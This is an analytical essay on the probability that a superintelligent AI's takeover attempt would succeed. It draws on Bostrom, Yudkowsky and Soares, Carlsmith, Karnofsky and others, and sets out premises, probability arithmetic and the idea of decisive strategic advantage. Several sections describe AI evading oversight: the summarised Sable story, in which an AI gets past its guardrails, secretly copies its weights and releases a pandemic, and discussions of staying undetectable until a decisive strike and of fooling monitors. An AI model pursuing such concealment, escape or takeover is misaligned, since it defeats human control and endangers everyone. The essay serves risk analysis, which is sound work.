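# Would a superintelligent AI's takeover attempt succeed? The argument from superhuman cognitive advantage

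## The question and the terms it needs

Some researchers who study the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence believe that an AI far more intelligent than humanity would almost surely succeed if it tried to take control of the world. A takeover attempt is a deliberate effort by one or more AI systems to seize control that humans have not granted and could not take back. These researchers have in mind a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with what its developers and users intend. The question is how likely such an attempt is to succeed. This probability, P(success | attempt), is the success conditional.

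The vertical bar means "given that", so the expression assumes an attempt. It sets aside whether AI will turn out misaligned and whether a misaligned AI would seek power, both of which are disputed. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) examines the thesis that agents with widely different goals would all have reason to gather power, because power helps with almost any goal. He argues that the leading defences of this thesis do not establish it in a form strong enough to support the fear of AI power-seeking. If he is right, attempts may be rare, but that would not show that an attempt would fail.

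Whether a takeover attempt would succeed deserves more separate treatment than it gets. The title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, combines every step from building a superintelligence to human extinction into one claim. Yudkowsky and Soares lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on superintelligence since 2001. A review of the book in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, separates the steps and lists "would misaligned AI actually succeed" among three questions the book leaves open, along with how hard alignment is and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) also treats power-seeking and disempowerment as separate claims.

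A takeover attempt succeeds if it results in disempowerment, meaning that humans lose control over what happens to them and to civilisation. Extinction would be one form of disempowerment, and the form Yudkowsky and Soares expect, but people could also live on under a power they could not remove. An AI that steals a fortune and cripples a power grid before engineers shut it down has failed.

The idea behind this argument dates from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that humans would have the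 means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Yudkowsky (2008) wrote the chapter on AI for an Oxford University Press volume on global catastrophic risks. The standard book-length treatment is *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He starts with the example of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas. He also describes a "decisive strategic advantage", which is a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination.

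### What counts as superintelligence

The chance that a takeover attempt would succeed must depend on how capable the AI is and on the world it would have to overcome. The claim that victory is nearly certain is about superintelligence in particular, so it matters a good deal where the threshold for superintelligence lies.

Bostrom defines a superintelligence as a mind that thinks far better than humans do "in virtually all domains of interest". He compares machines with individual humans, using the best human brains as the standard in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) and the best current human minds in his 2014 book.

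Yudkowsky and Soares describe superintelligence in two ways. They call an AI an "artificial superintelligence" once it "exceeds every human at almost every mental task". On its own, that is arguably a lower bar than Bostrom's, since it does not require a wide margin. But they also say that the AI they worry about is "smarter than humanity collectively", which is a much higher bar. A system could beat every living physicist at physics and every general at strategy and still fall short of what hundreds of thousands of specialists achieve together, with their laboratories, archives and habit of checking each other's work. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* sets a threshold similar to the second, above what large collections of top human experts could do if combined.

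The difference matters because a takeover attempt would face governments, companies and armies, and rarely a single person. The case for near-certain success is easiest to make for an AI that can out-think all of them combined. But defining superintelligence that way assumes part of the conclusion, and it makes it harder to show that anyone will build such an AI.

Under either notion, a superintelligence may still be unable to win at some things. In *Superintelligent*, a 2016 reference entry, Yudkowsky grades machine performance in each domain as subhuman, par-human, weakly superhuman, strongly superhuman or optimal, meaning that no better performance is possible. A superintelligence is either strongly superhuman or optimal in every cognitive domain. His example of optimal performance is tic-tac-toe, which a superintelligence plays perfectly but cannot win against a competent human, because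 perfect play on both sides leads to a draw. Much of the disagreement about takeover is over how closely the real world resembles tic-tac-toe, where there is a low ceiling on what skill can achieve, and how closely it resembles chess, where the ceiling is higher.

### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom distinguishes three ways in which an intellect could be super.

Bostrom defines a speed superintelligence as a system that can do all that a human mind can do, but several orders of magnitude faster. His example is a software emulation of a human brain running on fast hardware. At ten thousand times human speed, it would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it would do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. Because the outside world would seem almost frozen to it, Bostrom expects such a mind to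 prefer digital work to anything that involves waiting for physical objects or people.

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing system, including present-day humanity. Bostrom imagines "MegaEarth", a planet with today's communication technology and a million times today's population. If one in ten billion people is a scientist of Newton's or Einstein's calibre, MegaEarth has 700,000 such scientists alive at once.

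A quality superintelligence thinks at least as fast as a human and is vastly smarter in kind. Its advantage over humans would resemble our advantage over other animals, which is the closest example we have. Some elephants and whales probably have brains with more raw computing power than ours, but no amount of extra time or additional animals would enable them to do algebra.

The three forms suit different problems. Speed helps with long chains of steps that must be done in order, while numbers help with problems that can be divided into parts. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, but ten people searching in parallel finish only a little sooner than one. Bostrom suspects that only quality can solve some problems, perhaps including some in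 strategy. He thinks the distinction matters less over time, since any one of the three forms could develop the technology to build the other two.

MegaEarth is the weakest of the examples. One participant in the reading group objected that Europe in 1700 had fewer than 200 million people and still produced Newton, while today's far larger scientific workforce has not produced proportionally more Newtons. By his own count, drawn from four lists of significant advances, advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. He attributed the decline to the limited attention a field can give new results. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. An informal count discussed on a forum can't establish the cause, but either explanation is a reason to doubt that a million times as many minds would produce anything close to a million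 times the results.

### The advantages of digital minds

Bostrom lists hardware and software advantages of running on a computer as reasons to expect machines to reach any of these forms.

Computer hardware has several advantages over the brain. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a 2 GHz processor runs through two billion cycles, ten million times as many. Nerve signals travel at 120 metres a second or less, while optical signals between processors can travel at the speed of light, over two million times faster. Signal speed also limits size. For a signal to cross a brain and return within ten milliseconds, the brain must be smaller than about 0.11 cubic metres, but an electronic system under the same constraint could be as large as a dwarf planet. The skull has room for somewhat fewer than 100 billion neurons, whereas a computer can fill a warehouse. Human working memory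 holds only four or five items at a time, and machine designers need not copy that limit.

These ratios compare individual components, so "ten million times" is not an estimate of how much faster a machine would think than a person. The brain makes up for slow neurons by running enormous numbers of them at once. Bostrom himself wrote in 2014 that the brain's total computing power still compared favourably with that of computers, although the best supercomputers were just coming within the range of plausible estimates for the brain.

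The software advantages seem more important for a takeover. Engineers can change one parameter of a digital mind and watch what happens, which is far harder to do with a living brain. They can also copy the mind, or it might copy itself, as many times as the available hardware allows. Bostrom wrote on the website Edge in 2009 that each copy can start with everything its predecessors learned. Copies can also pool memories. A billion instances might synchronise every hour, so that each knows what any of them found out, though Bostrom adds that this requires a shared format for storing memories. A group of copies with a common goal would also avoid the coordination problems of human organisations, such as conspirators having to recruit people who may reveal the plan. This advantage depends on the copies all wanting the same state of the world. If each wants to keep itself running, they may be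 rivals.

Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on these advantages. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), the fictional scenario in their book suggests that an AI no cleverer than a "moderately genius human" would already outcompete humanity. It could copy itself almost instantly, whereas a human takes about twenty years to reach adulthood. It could also think faster and work around the clock, so on this view takeover would not require a mind beyond human understanding.

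### What the success conditional does to an estimate of risk

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written for the funder Open Philanthropy, divides the case for worry into premises and gives each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones are true. The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, strategy, hacking or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they model with reasonable accuracy what gaining power over humans would do for them.

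| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in misaligned ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
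| 5. This power-seeking grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, a drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

Multiplying gives

0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051,

or about 5%. The fifth factor is the closest thing in the list to a success conditional. The other five multiply to 0.128, so the total is simply 0.128 times whatever number stands in fifth place. Put in 0.95 and the risk is about 12%, roughly one in eight. Put in 0.005 and it is about 0.06%, less than one in 1,500. Reviewers of Carlsmith's draft did in fact give figures that far apart. The two totals differ by a factor of 190, with every assumption about timelines, incentives and alignment left as it was.

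Certainty that a takeover would succeed raises Carlsmith's total only to 12.8%, because the other premises cap it, while confidence that it would fail can bring the total arbitrarily close to zero. Carlsmith invites readers with other forecasts of AI progress to replace his first factor. Setting it to 1 gives totals of about 0.1%, 8% and 19% for the same three values of the fifth premise (0.005, 0.4 and 0.95).

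He asks readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". When he used low and high estimates for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. He also points to biases in the method. People hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so each added premise tends to lower the product, and it is hard to properly imagine a world in which the earlier premises have already come true. An appendix restates the argument in three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, again giving about 5%. But the 20% premise combines whether deployed systems would seek power with whether they would get it, so a reader can't tell how much of the risk depends on success.

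Carlsmith's fifth premise only approximates the success conditional. It applies after misaligned systems have done more than $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, so it leaves out every attempt that humans stop early. Counting those would lower the figure. It also covers the combined effect of many systems, which need not share a plan. But an APS system has to beat the best humans only at some tasks, and may be well short of superintelligence by either definition. Carlsmith did not think damage on that scale would necessarily lead to the disempowerment of humanity, especially if AI improved gradually enough for people to respond. His 40% estimate does not address an AI that already out-thinks all of humanity, which would leave people much less room to respond.

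## The argument that a superintelligence would win almost surely

Carlsmith's 40% estimate applies to AI systems that may outperform people at only some of the things that bring power. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a far stronger AI, which they think would almost surely win. Their argument has five premises, though they do not number them this way.

1. The AI far exceeds humanity in every relevant kind of thinking, such as planning, scientific research, hacking and persuasion.
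2. Such superiority converts into power over the world.
3. Routes to victory exist even from a weak start, when the AI has no body, army or property.
4. The AI chooses when to act.
5. No defender of comparable ability stops it.

If all five hold, a takeover attempt is close to certain to succeed.

Premise 1 is true almost by definition if superintelligence means an AI "smarter than humanity collectively", so the dispute is mostly about the other four. The argument needs premise 2 because a plan can't defeat anyone until it has been turned into money, machines, weapons or people who follow instructions. It needs premise 3 because the AI begins as software on computers that somebody else owns and can switch off. Premise 4 rules out the defenders' best chance, which is to catch the attacker before it is fully prepared. *The Problem*, MIRI's web statement of its case, describes an AI that makes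 itself indispensable or undetectable until it can strike decisively. Premise 5 fails if other AIs of similar strength take humanity's side. It is easier to satisfy if the attacker gets some people to help by paying, persuading or deceiving them, because they weaken the defence from inside.

Anyone who concludes from these premises that a superintelligence would win "almost surely" has to be nearly certain of each one. If premise 1 is granted and each of the other four has a probability of 90%, given that the earlier ones hold, then all four hold with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66%. For the product to reach 99%, each of the four would need a probability of about 99.75%. The product is only a lower bound on the AI's chance of winning, since the AI could win even if one of the premises were false, for instance by striking too early and still succeeding. Carlsmith also warns that such products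 tend to come out too low.

### The chapter "We'd Lose"

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their sixth chapter that humanity would lose. Its online supplement, *We'd Lose*, lists questions the chapter answers, including how an AI stuck inside a computer could threaten anyone and whether it would need a long time to develop a decisive technological advantage. Kraus (2025), reviewing the book for Lawfare in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, identifies the central comparison as a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army.

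However good their tactics, the cavalry's officers could plan for a larger enemy or a better-placed battery of guns, but not for combat aircraft or radar, because they had no idea that such things were possible. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to use inventions just as foreign to us, from parts of science that people do not yet understand. On this view, our inability to name the winning weapon today should not reassure us.

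Their other main reason is speed, since a machine could in principle think thousands of times faster than a person. As a minimum, MIRI imagines a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed. In a week they would do 10,000 weeks of thinking, about 192 years, which MIRI counts as two hundred years of scientific progress. That is about the time from 1825 to the present. So if progress depended only on thinking, the AI would need about a week to put humanity in the position of the cavalry regiment.

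MIRI concedes that progress depends on more than thinking. A car that goes a hundred times faster does not make grocery shopping a hundred times faster, because traffic and time in the store still slow the trip. Similarly, the need to test new technology limits how much faster thinking can speed up its development. But MIRI argues that a fast thinker would find ways to test less. Space probe designers, for whom every trial is slow and expensive, plan carefully and run cheap simulations, and an AI could approach every project this way. Kraus accepts that such methods could bring very large speed-ups but doubts that they would make radical inventions easy, especially for an AI that is only moderately superhuman. The progress made in the two centuries after 1825 required mines, railways, factories and the labour of billions of people as well as thought.

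Another gap in the cavalry comparison is that the modern army already has tanks, fuel and trained crews, whereas a newly trained AI has nothing comparable. It is easy to believe that a side with vastly better technology would win, but harder to explain how software on somebody else's servers would acquire that technology, as premise 3 requires.

### The story of Sable

Yudkowsky and Soares answer with a three-chapter story about Sable, a fictional AI that finishes training in the near future. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. It gets past its safety guardrails and secretly copies out its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that it can run where nobody is watching. It gains access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. It improves itself into a true superintelligence only after that. It then invents microscopic self-replicating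 factories, covers the Earth with power plants and solar panels, and launches probes into space.

Sable is not yet a superintelligence when it does the dangerous early work, during which discovery could still stop it. This fits the authors' view that a "moderately genius human" level would be enough, but it also means that the army comparison cannot support the early chapters, because Sable has no unknown technology at that stage. It has stealth, many copies of itself and good judgement, and it faces people who could switch it off if they understood what was happening.

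Kraus treats the obstacles in the story as chances to stop Sable. Developers could take it as a warning when an AI starts to reason in a language they can't read. AI companies could guard their model weights better, and biology laboratories could tighten their security. Cheap, fast language models could read everything a more capable system writes and flag signs of malice. Kraus also finds the world around Sable strangely passive. Its developers do no real safety testing, hundreds of companies adopt it uncritically, and intelligence agencies blame its cyberattacks on human hackers. The plague lasts for years, and no one suspects an autonomous AI.

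These objections weaken the particular story more than the claim behind it. A real AI that met tighter laboratory security could look for a different way in, and at many points in the story Sable does try several tactics, only some of which succeed. But a writer decides which tactics succeed, so a story can show that a sequence of events is possible without showing how many similar sequences would end with engineers shutting the system down.

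### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

Yudkowsky and Soares do not offer Sable as a forecast. AI Frontiers reports that they separate "hard calls" about the future, such as which strategy an AI would use, from "easy calls" about the outcome. Their example of an easy call is the result of a chess game between a human and the program Stockfish. Everybody knows that Stockfish will win, even though nobody can say which moves it will play.

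Yudkowsky developed this idea in an early essay, *Belief in Intelligence*. If he had to guess the next move of Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, or of a lesser grandmaster, he would in either case guess the move that looked best to him. His belief that Kasparov is the better player affects only how he expects the game to end, by making him assign more probability to positions that Kasparov has won. Similarly, when a friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city, he cannot predict a single turn but is confident that the car will end up at the airport.

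According to the essay, the passenger can have this confidence only if he knows that his friend wants to reach the airport, plans well enough to get there, and knows the city. In the case of takeover, the success conditional already assumes that the AI wants to take over, because it assumes an attempt, and Premise 1 covers the AI's ability to plan. The equivalent of knowing the city is harder to establish, because an AI's knowledge of the world comes largely from records, and some of the facts that decide a conflict, such as how a particular general will react, are not recorded. The friend also has no opponent, and the passenger would be less sure of catching his flight if he knew that the police were putting up roadblocks.

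Chess does have an opponent, and there the confidence has numbers behind it. Chess players have Elo ratings, a measure of playing strength from which one can calculate the expected score between two players. Counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, the stronger player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where d is the gap in rating points. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* gives Stockfish a rating of 3700, against a human record of 2882. A gap of 818 points gives an expected score of 0.991, so the best human player in history would collect about one point in 112 games. The same essay shows positions that a person can see at once are drawn and that Stockfish misjudges. The program wins anyway. This suggests that premise 1 demands more than it has to, because a player can win nearly always without being better at every part of the game. Nor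 would numbers save the human side. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* argues that AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess in less than a day, could easily beat all of humanity playing together, though nobody has run the experiment. Its moral is nonetheless that "superintelligence is not omnipotence".

Stuart Russell, co-author of the most widely used AI textbook, extends the chess comparison to takeover. In a passage that MIRI quotes, he calls the world "a larger chess board" on which machines may one day make better moves than people do. But Elo ratings are based on thousands of finished games, and no AI has yet played a game of this kind against humanity. Without that record, "it would win because it is more intelligent" can become an empty phrase. *The Futility of Intelligence* argues that calling an AI's advantage "intelligence" doesn't help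 anyone predict anything about it that they could not predict before.

*AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* fills in the phrase by defining intelligence as whatever lets a system choose what happens despite opposition. On that definition, building something more intelligent than all humans means giving up control to it, so premise 2 cannot be false. But even if an AI were better than everyone at mathematics, programming and planning, it would still be an open question whether it was intelligent in this sense. The answer would depend on the game itself and on where the two sides start.

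#### Does the game leave room for skill?

In tic-tac-toe, greater intelligence gives no advantage between competent players. The reference entry *rich domain* defines the opposite case. A domain is rich, relative to our intelligence, if it has too many possible strategies for us to search them all to find the best ones, and if we can't easily use its known rules to rule out a player reaching some particular goal. The entry's examples run from tic-tac-toe, treated as pure logic, through chess, Go, the human brain and the internet, to the real world.

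Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* argues that even small games become rich when they are played in the physical world. A chess player can annoy the opponent, bribe the referee or move a piece while nobody is looking. Yudkowsky makes the same point about tic-tac-toe, where a superintelligence that badly wanted to win might sabotage the other player. But humans can also act outside the rules of a game. Anyone can stop Stockfish from winning by closing the laptop, and people fighting an AI could cut its power as long as they control the electricity.

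Richness also isn't enough to support the argument. In a rich game, people cannot foresee everything a superior player might do, but that player can still lose. A game can have an enormous number of possible positions and still reward skill only a little, if chance decides most of the outcome or if players can observe and affect very little of the board. For practical purposes, the Arbital entry recommends assuming at least a one-in-three probability that a superintelligence with more than very narrow options is "cognitively uncontainable", meaning that we could not anticipate all its strategies. A one-in-three probability is far below "almost surely", though it is high enough to justify caution in designing an AI.

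#### How large a head start is large enough?

Chess players begin with equal armies, and an engine that gives away enough pieces loses to an amateur. Humanity would begin with nearly everything.

*AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* argues that a small, consistent edge would be enough for a superintelligence to win. Its example is Dota 2, a team video game with player ratings from 0 to about 14,000. Every 1,500 points added to one player's rating multiplies the team's odds of winning by about 3. A top player is rated some 12,000 points above the average, or eight times 1,500, so the odds are 3⁸ to 1, or 6,561 to 1. The example shows that small differences compound, but in Dota 2 both teams start each match on equal terms, and a team that is defeated loses only that match.

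A standard result about gambling shows that a player with an edge can still be likely to lose if it starts with few resources and defeat is final. Suppose the AI and humanity meet in a series of contests, each for one unit of resources. The AI wins each contest with probability p and is finished if it runs out of units. Against an opponent with vastly more units, its chance of ruin is ((1 − p)/p)^k, where k is the number of units it starts with. With p at 52%, the chance of ruin is 92% if the AI starts with one unit, 45% with ten and 2% with fifty. A player with a slight edge therefore wins almost surely if it has decent reserves, but loses almost surely if it doesn't. Reserves matter much less when the edge is large. With p at 90%, the chance of ruin is 11% from one unit and about 1% from two.

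Whether humanity's head start is large enough therefore depends on how big the AI's advantage is in each encounter, especially the early ones, when the AI has so few resources that a small loss could finish it. Yudkowsky and Soares think the advantage is overwhelming. If they are right, their chess analogy supports confidence that the AI would win. If the advantage is moderate at first and grows as the AI gathers resources, the outcome depends heavily on whether the AI survives the early encounters.

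### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, thinks AIs could defeat humanity without being superintelligent. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he imagines AIs that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do, and no more. He argues that they could still win because there would be an enormous number of them.

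It works because training an AI costs far more computing power than running it. Karnofsky draws his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimates the computing needs of human-level AI. He assumes that training takes 10³⁰ FLOP, or basic arithmetic operations, and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ of them per second. The computing power that went into training would then run one copy for

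10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds,

which is about 317 million years. Divide the time among many copies and whoever trained the AI could run some 300 million of them for a year each. That is over a thousand times the workforce of Intel or Google, over a hundred times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and roughly 6% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky regards it as a starting point, because the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and do research on how to run more copies on the same machines.

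The result is only as reliable as the ratio between the two amounts of computing power. Many recent models work through long chains of reasoning before they answer, so each takes more computing power to run. If a copy needed a hundred times as much as Karnofsky assumed, the same hardware would support about 3 million copies. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025), published by Epoch AI, tries to estimate the number from real use. It compares the number of tokens (fragments of text that language models process) that AIs get through in a day with the number a human worker gets through by reading, thinking and writing. The article works with a figure of 7 million digital workers, and its abstract puts OpenAI's capacity at tens of millions. Both figures cover only the narrow set of tasks that AI could do in October 2025.

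Forecasts are higher. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very fast progress, predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human speed on 6% of its computing power, which equals the thinking time of 50 million people. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, uses the same number in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he asks readers to suppose that a "country of geniuses" with a population of 50 million appeared around 2027 (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). Fortune (2026) quotes his verdict that such a country, if it chose to, would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world".

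Karnofsky's version has an advantage over the one in "We'd Lose" because it makes premise 2 much less mysterious. No one has met a superintelligence, but everyone knows roughly what hundreds of millions of skilled people can do. Karnofsky compares the AIs to a huge and fast-growing population of skilled humans on another planet who try to bring down civilisation using only the internet. Most people would find that alarming without hearing about any unknown technology.

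But the argument assumes that the AIs are united. Karnofsky asks us to suppose that humans, "for some weird reason", keep building AIs that coordinate with each other to overthrow humanity. He considers the objection that many companies and governments would have AIs and keep each other in check, and answers that what matters is how the AIs' total number and resources compare with those of humans. That is right if the AIs are all on one side. If half of them keep working for their owners, the same calculation gives the defenders 150 million extra workers.

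He also concedes that people could make the AIs' task harder by unplugging the servers, but he expects a large population of AIs to find somewhere safe from shutdown, by recruiting human allies or by hiding what they are doing from the companies that run them. On warning signs, he compares the AIs to a population before a revolution, which mostly avoids doomed, isolated attacks and then moves quickly once it sees a chance to win together. The comparison is apt, but many revolutions with large populations behind them fail. Karnofsky concludes that such AIs *could* defeat everyone and that people should be very nervous about it. Like Amodei's "fairly good shot", this is a claim about serious danger, and it is not obvious how the argument from numbers could establish near-certainty.

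### Many routes and many steps

A superintelligence might be almost sure to win because it would have more than one way to do so. MIRI writes that it could prepare and attempt many approaches to takeover at the same time, and that "only one of them needs to work".

Suppose an AI has ten routes to takeover, each with a 30% chance of success, and needs only one to work. If the routes are independent, all ten fail with probability 0.7¹⁰, or just under 3%, so the AI wins about 97% of the time. If the routes are fully correlated, they succeed or fail together, and the AI's chance of winning is 30%, the same as with a single route.

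Real routes to takeover would be partly dependent on one another, because nearly all of them need the AI to secure computing power that people cannot switch off and to stay hidden while it prepares. Even a small amount of shared dependence can greatly lower the chance that at least one route works. Suppose there is a 50% chance that people keep the ability to shut the AI down and no route works, and a 50% chance that they don't and each route works 60% of the time. Each route still has a 30% chance overall, but the chance that at least one of ten works is only about 50%, and having a thousand routes would not raise it above 50%.

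The chance of success is lower for a single long plan. If a plan has ten steps and each independently succeeds with probability 90%, the whole plan succeeds with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. People who doubt takeover stories often reason like this, and they have a point about stories like Sable's, but the calculation assumes that the AI can't adapt. If each step has two independent ways through, each at 90%, a step fails only 1% of the time and the plan succeeds 90% of the time. Stockfish changes its plan when an opponent blocks it, and MIRI expects a superintelligence to be as flexible. The steps may also be correlated, this time in the AI's favour, since an AI clever enough to get through the first five is probably clever enough for the rest.

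The AI can second-guess and reroute like this only if it is still free after a failure, and in a takeover, one failure might expose it. Let e be the chance that a failed try exposes the AI and ends the attempt for good, and suppose the AI tries its independent routes one after another, each with a 30% chance of success.

| Chance that a failure exposes the AI | Success with ten routes | Success with unlimited routes |
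|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | 100% |
| 10% | 80% | 81% |
| 20% | 68% | 68% |
| 50% | 46% | 46% |
| 100% | 30% | 30% |

The last column follows from the formula p / (p + (1 − p)e), where p is the chance that a single route works and e is the chance that a failure exposes the AI. Extra routes hardly help once failures carry even a modest risk of exposure. With e at 50%, the AI would need a p of about 90% to reach a 95% chance overall, and most of that 95% would come from the chance that a single route works.

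If the AI tries every route at once, as MIRI suggests, it doesn't have to wait for one to fail before trying the next, but with ten routes it has to keep ten preparations secret instead of one. If people have an independent 10% chance of discovering each, the chance that all ten stay secret is 35%, the same as for the ten-step plan. The many-routes arithmetic also applies to defense. Kraus's obstacles are a set of safeguards, and ten independent safeguards that each catch the AI 30% of the time would let it through only 3% of the time. Here correlation helps the AI, because if it can fool one monitor, it may well be able to fool the others.

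Which of these structures fits depends on the stage. Early failures may do an AI little harm. People can mistake a blocked intrusion for ordinary crime or a strange output for a bug, and Karnofsky expects scattered incidents in which AIs cause trouble but the world keeps using them. In that phase e is low and an AI can make many attempts. Once an AI strikes openly, however, everyone knows what is happening, and it either wins or faces all the force that humans still command. Suppose nine steps of preparation have two ways through each, so that each step succeeds 99% of the time, and the strike itself succeeds 90% of the time. The total chance of success is 82%, and even perfect preparation would raise it only to 90%.

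So a takeover is nearly certain to succeed only if its last step is. An AI that can choose when to take that step has good reason to wait until its lead is large enough that the step is unlikely to fail, provided that people let it build such a lead.

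## Decisive strategic advantage: what it is and how large a lead it takes

Bostrom calls a lead large enough to let its holder take over the world a decisive strategic advantage. A leader might have this advantage and never use it. How large the lead must be depends on the competition. According to the EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology that would have let its owner rule the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

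The success conditional splits into two parts, depending on whether the AI has this advantage when it strikes. If D stands for having it, then

P(success | attempt) = P(D | attempt) × P(success | D, attempt) + P(not D | attempt) × P(success | not D, attempt).

An AI that has a decisive strategic advantage and uses it wins more or less by definition, so the probability that its takeover attempt succeeds is close to 1. Suppose that 60% of attempts come from AIs with the advantage, and that attempts without it succeed 20% of the time. Then the overall success rate is about 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 68%. Success is nearly certain only if AIs almost never attempt a takeover without the advantage, or usually win without it too.

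### Lesser advantages

Weaker kinds of superiority are easy to confuse with a decisive strategic advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, writes in *The Free World Must Prevail* that superintelligence will give "a decisive economic and military advantage". But a country that could win any conventional war might still be unable to rule the world, because its rivals have nuclear weapons. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this kind of superiority "subnuclear dominance". It might come, for example, from next-generation drones or a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. Only what they call a "strategic monopoly", which also overturns the nuclear balance and leaves rivals at the leader's mercy, would be decisive in Bostrom's sense.

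Economic dominance is not enough either. In *Superintelligence 7*, a later guide from the reading group on Bostrom's book, Katja Grace (2014) points out that all the copies of an AI together could be worth more than the rest of humanity's efforts without giving anybody a strategic advantage, because thousands of companies and governments might each control some of the copies. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who contributed a dissenting view to the guide, thinks an economically dominant firm is more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to start stealing the world's resources without serious repercussions.

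A third kind of advantage would let an AI do terrible damage but not take control. Kaj Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, calls it a "major strategic advantage" and defines it as enough to cause a catastrophe that seriously harms human well-being worldwide and kills ten million people or more. An AI could reach that level with one dangerous skill, such as designing pathogens, while remaining mediocre at everything else. It might not even need superhuman skill, since a person of ordinary intelligence with authority over a nuclear arsenal can start a world war.

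Ruling the world takes much more than killing large numbers of people. An AI that killed hundreds of millions could still lose to the survivors, who would now know what they were fighting. But an AI that killed everyone and destroyed itself would have disempowered humanity without being able to rule. So a decisive strategic advantage is sufficient for a takeover attempt to end in disempowerment, but not strictly necessary.

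### How a leader could pull away

In the fifth chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks whether one AI project could get far enough ahead of the others to gain a decisive strategic advantage. His answer depends on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, a period he calls the takeoff, and on how much time separates the leading project from the next.

To estimate the gap, he looks at past technology races. China kept silk production to itself for over two thousand years, but such gaps have narrowed as knowledge has spread faster. In the twentieth century, the United States and the Soviet Union were about 49 months apart on the fission bomb, 36 on the fusion bomb, 4 on satellites, 1 on human spaceflight, 4 on intercontinental missiles and 60 on missiles that carry several independently aimed warheads. The side that was behind often had help from spies, and it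 also gained from just knowing that the technology was possible.

If a takeoff lasts hours or days, even the shortest of these gaps lets the leader finish before anyone else begins. If it lasts decades, several projects will go through it at the same time. Bostrom thinks a takeoff of months or a few years could produce either outcome, and he gives an example in which a modest lead is decisive. Suppose a project needs nine months to get from human level to the "crossover", the point after which the AI does most of the work of improving itself, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. The leader reaches the crossover in month 9 and strong superintelligence in month 12. A rival that started six months later reaches the crossover only in month 15. Bostrom compares them to two cyclists on a hill, where the gap widens once the first rider starts down the other side.

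A lead of a given length matters more when progress is faster. If capability doubles every D months, a project that is L months ahead is 2^(L/D) times as capable as its rival. A six-month lead therefore makes a project about 1.4 times as capable if capability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. Nobody knows how to measure strategic capability on such a scale, or which ratio would be decisive, so the formula can't be used to calculate how many months are enough. But it does explain why people who expect slow progress and people who expect an intelligence explosion can disagree about how much a six-month lead matters.

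Followers may also catch up by copying. Bostrom argues that a rival might need many months to switch to a better approach even if it could watch the leader closely. One member of Grace's reading group asked why a government with such good surveillance would not simply run the leader's code. Another replied that the government might be slow to accept that its own approach had lost, and that the code might be specific to the leader's hardware. But theft would do little to prevent a takeover by a misaligned AI, because the thief would be running another copy with the same goals.

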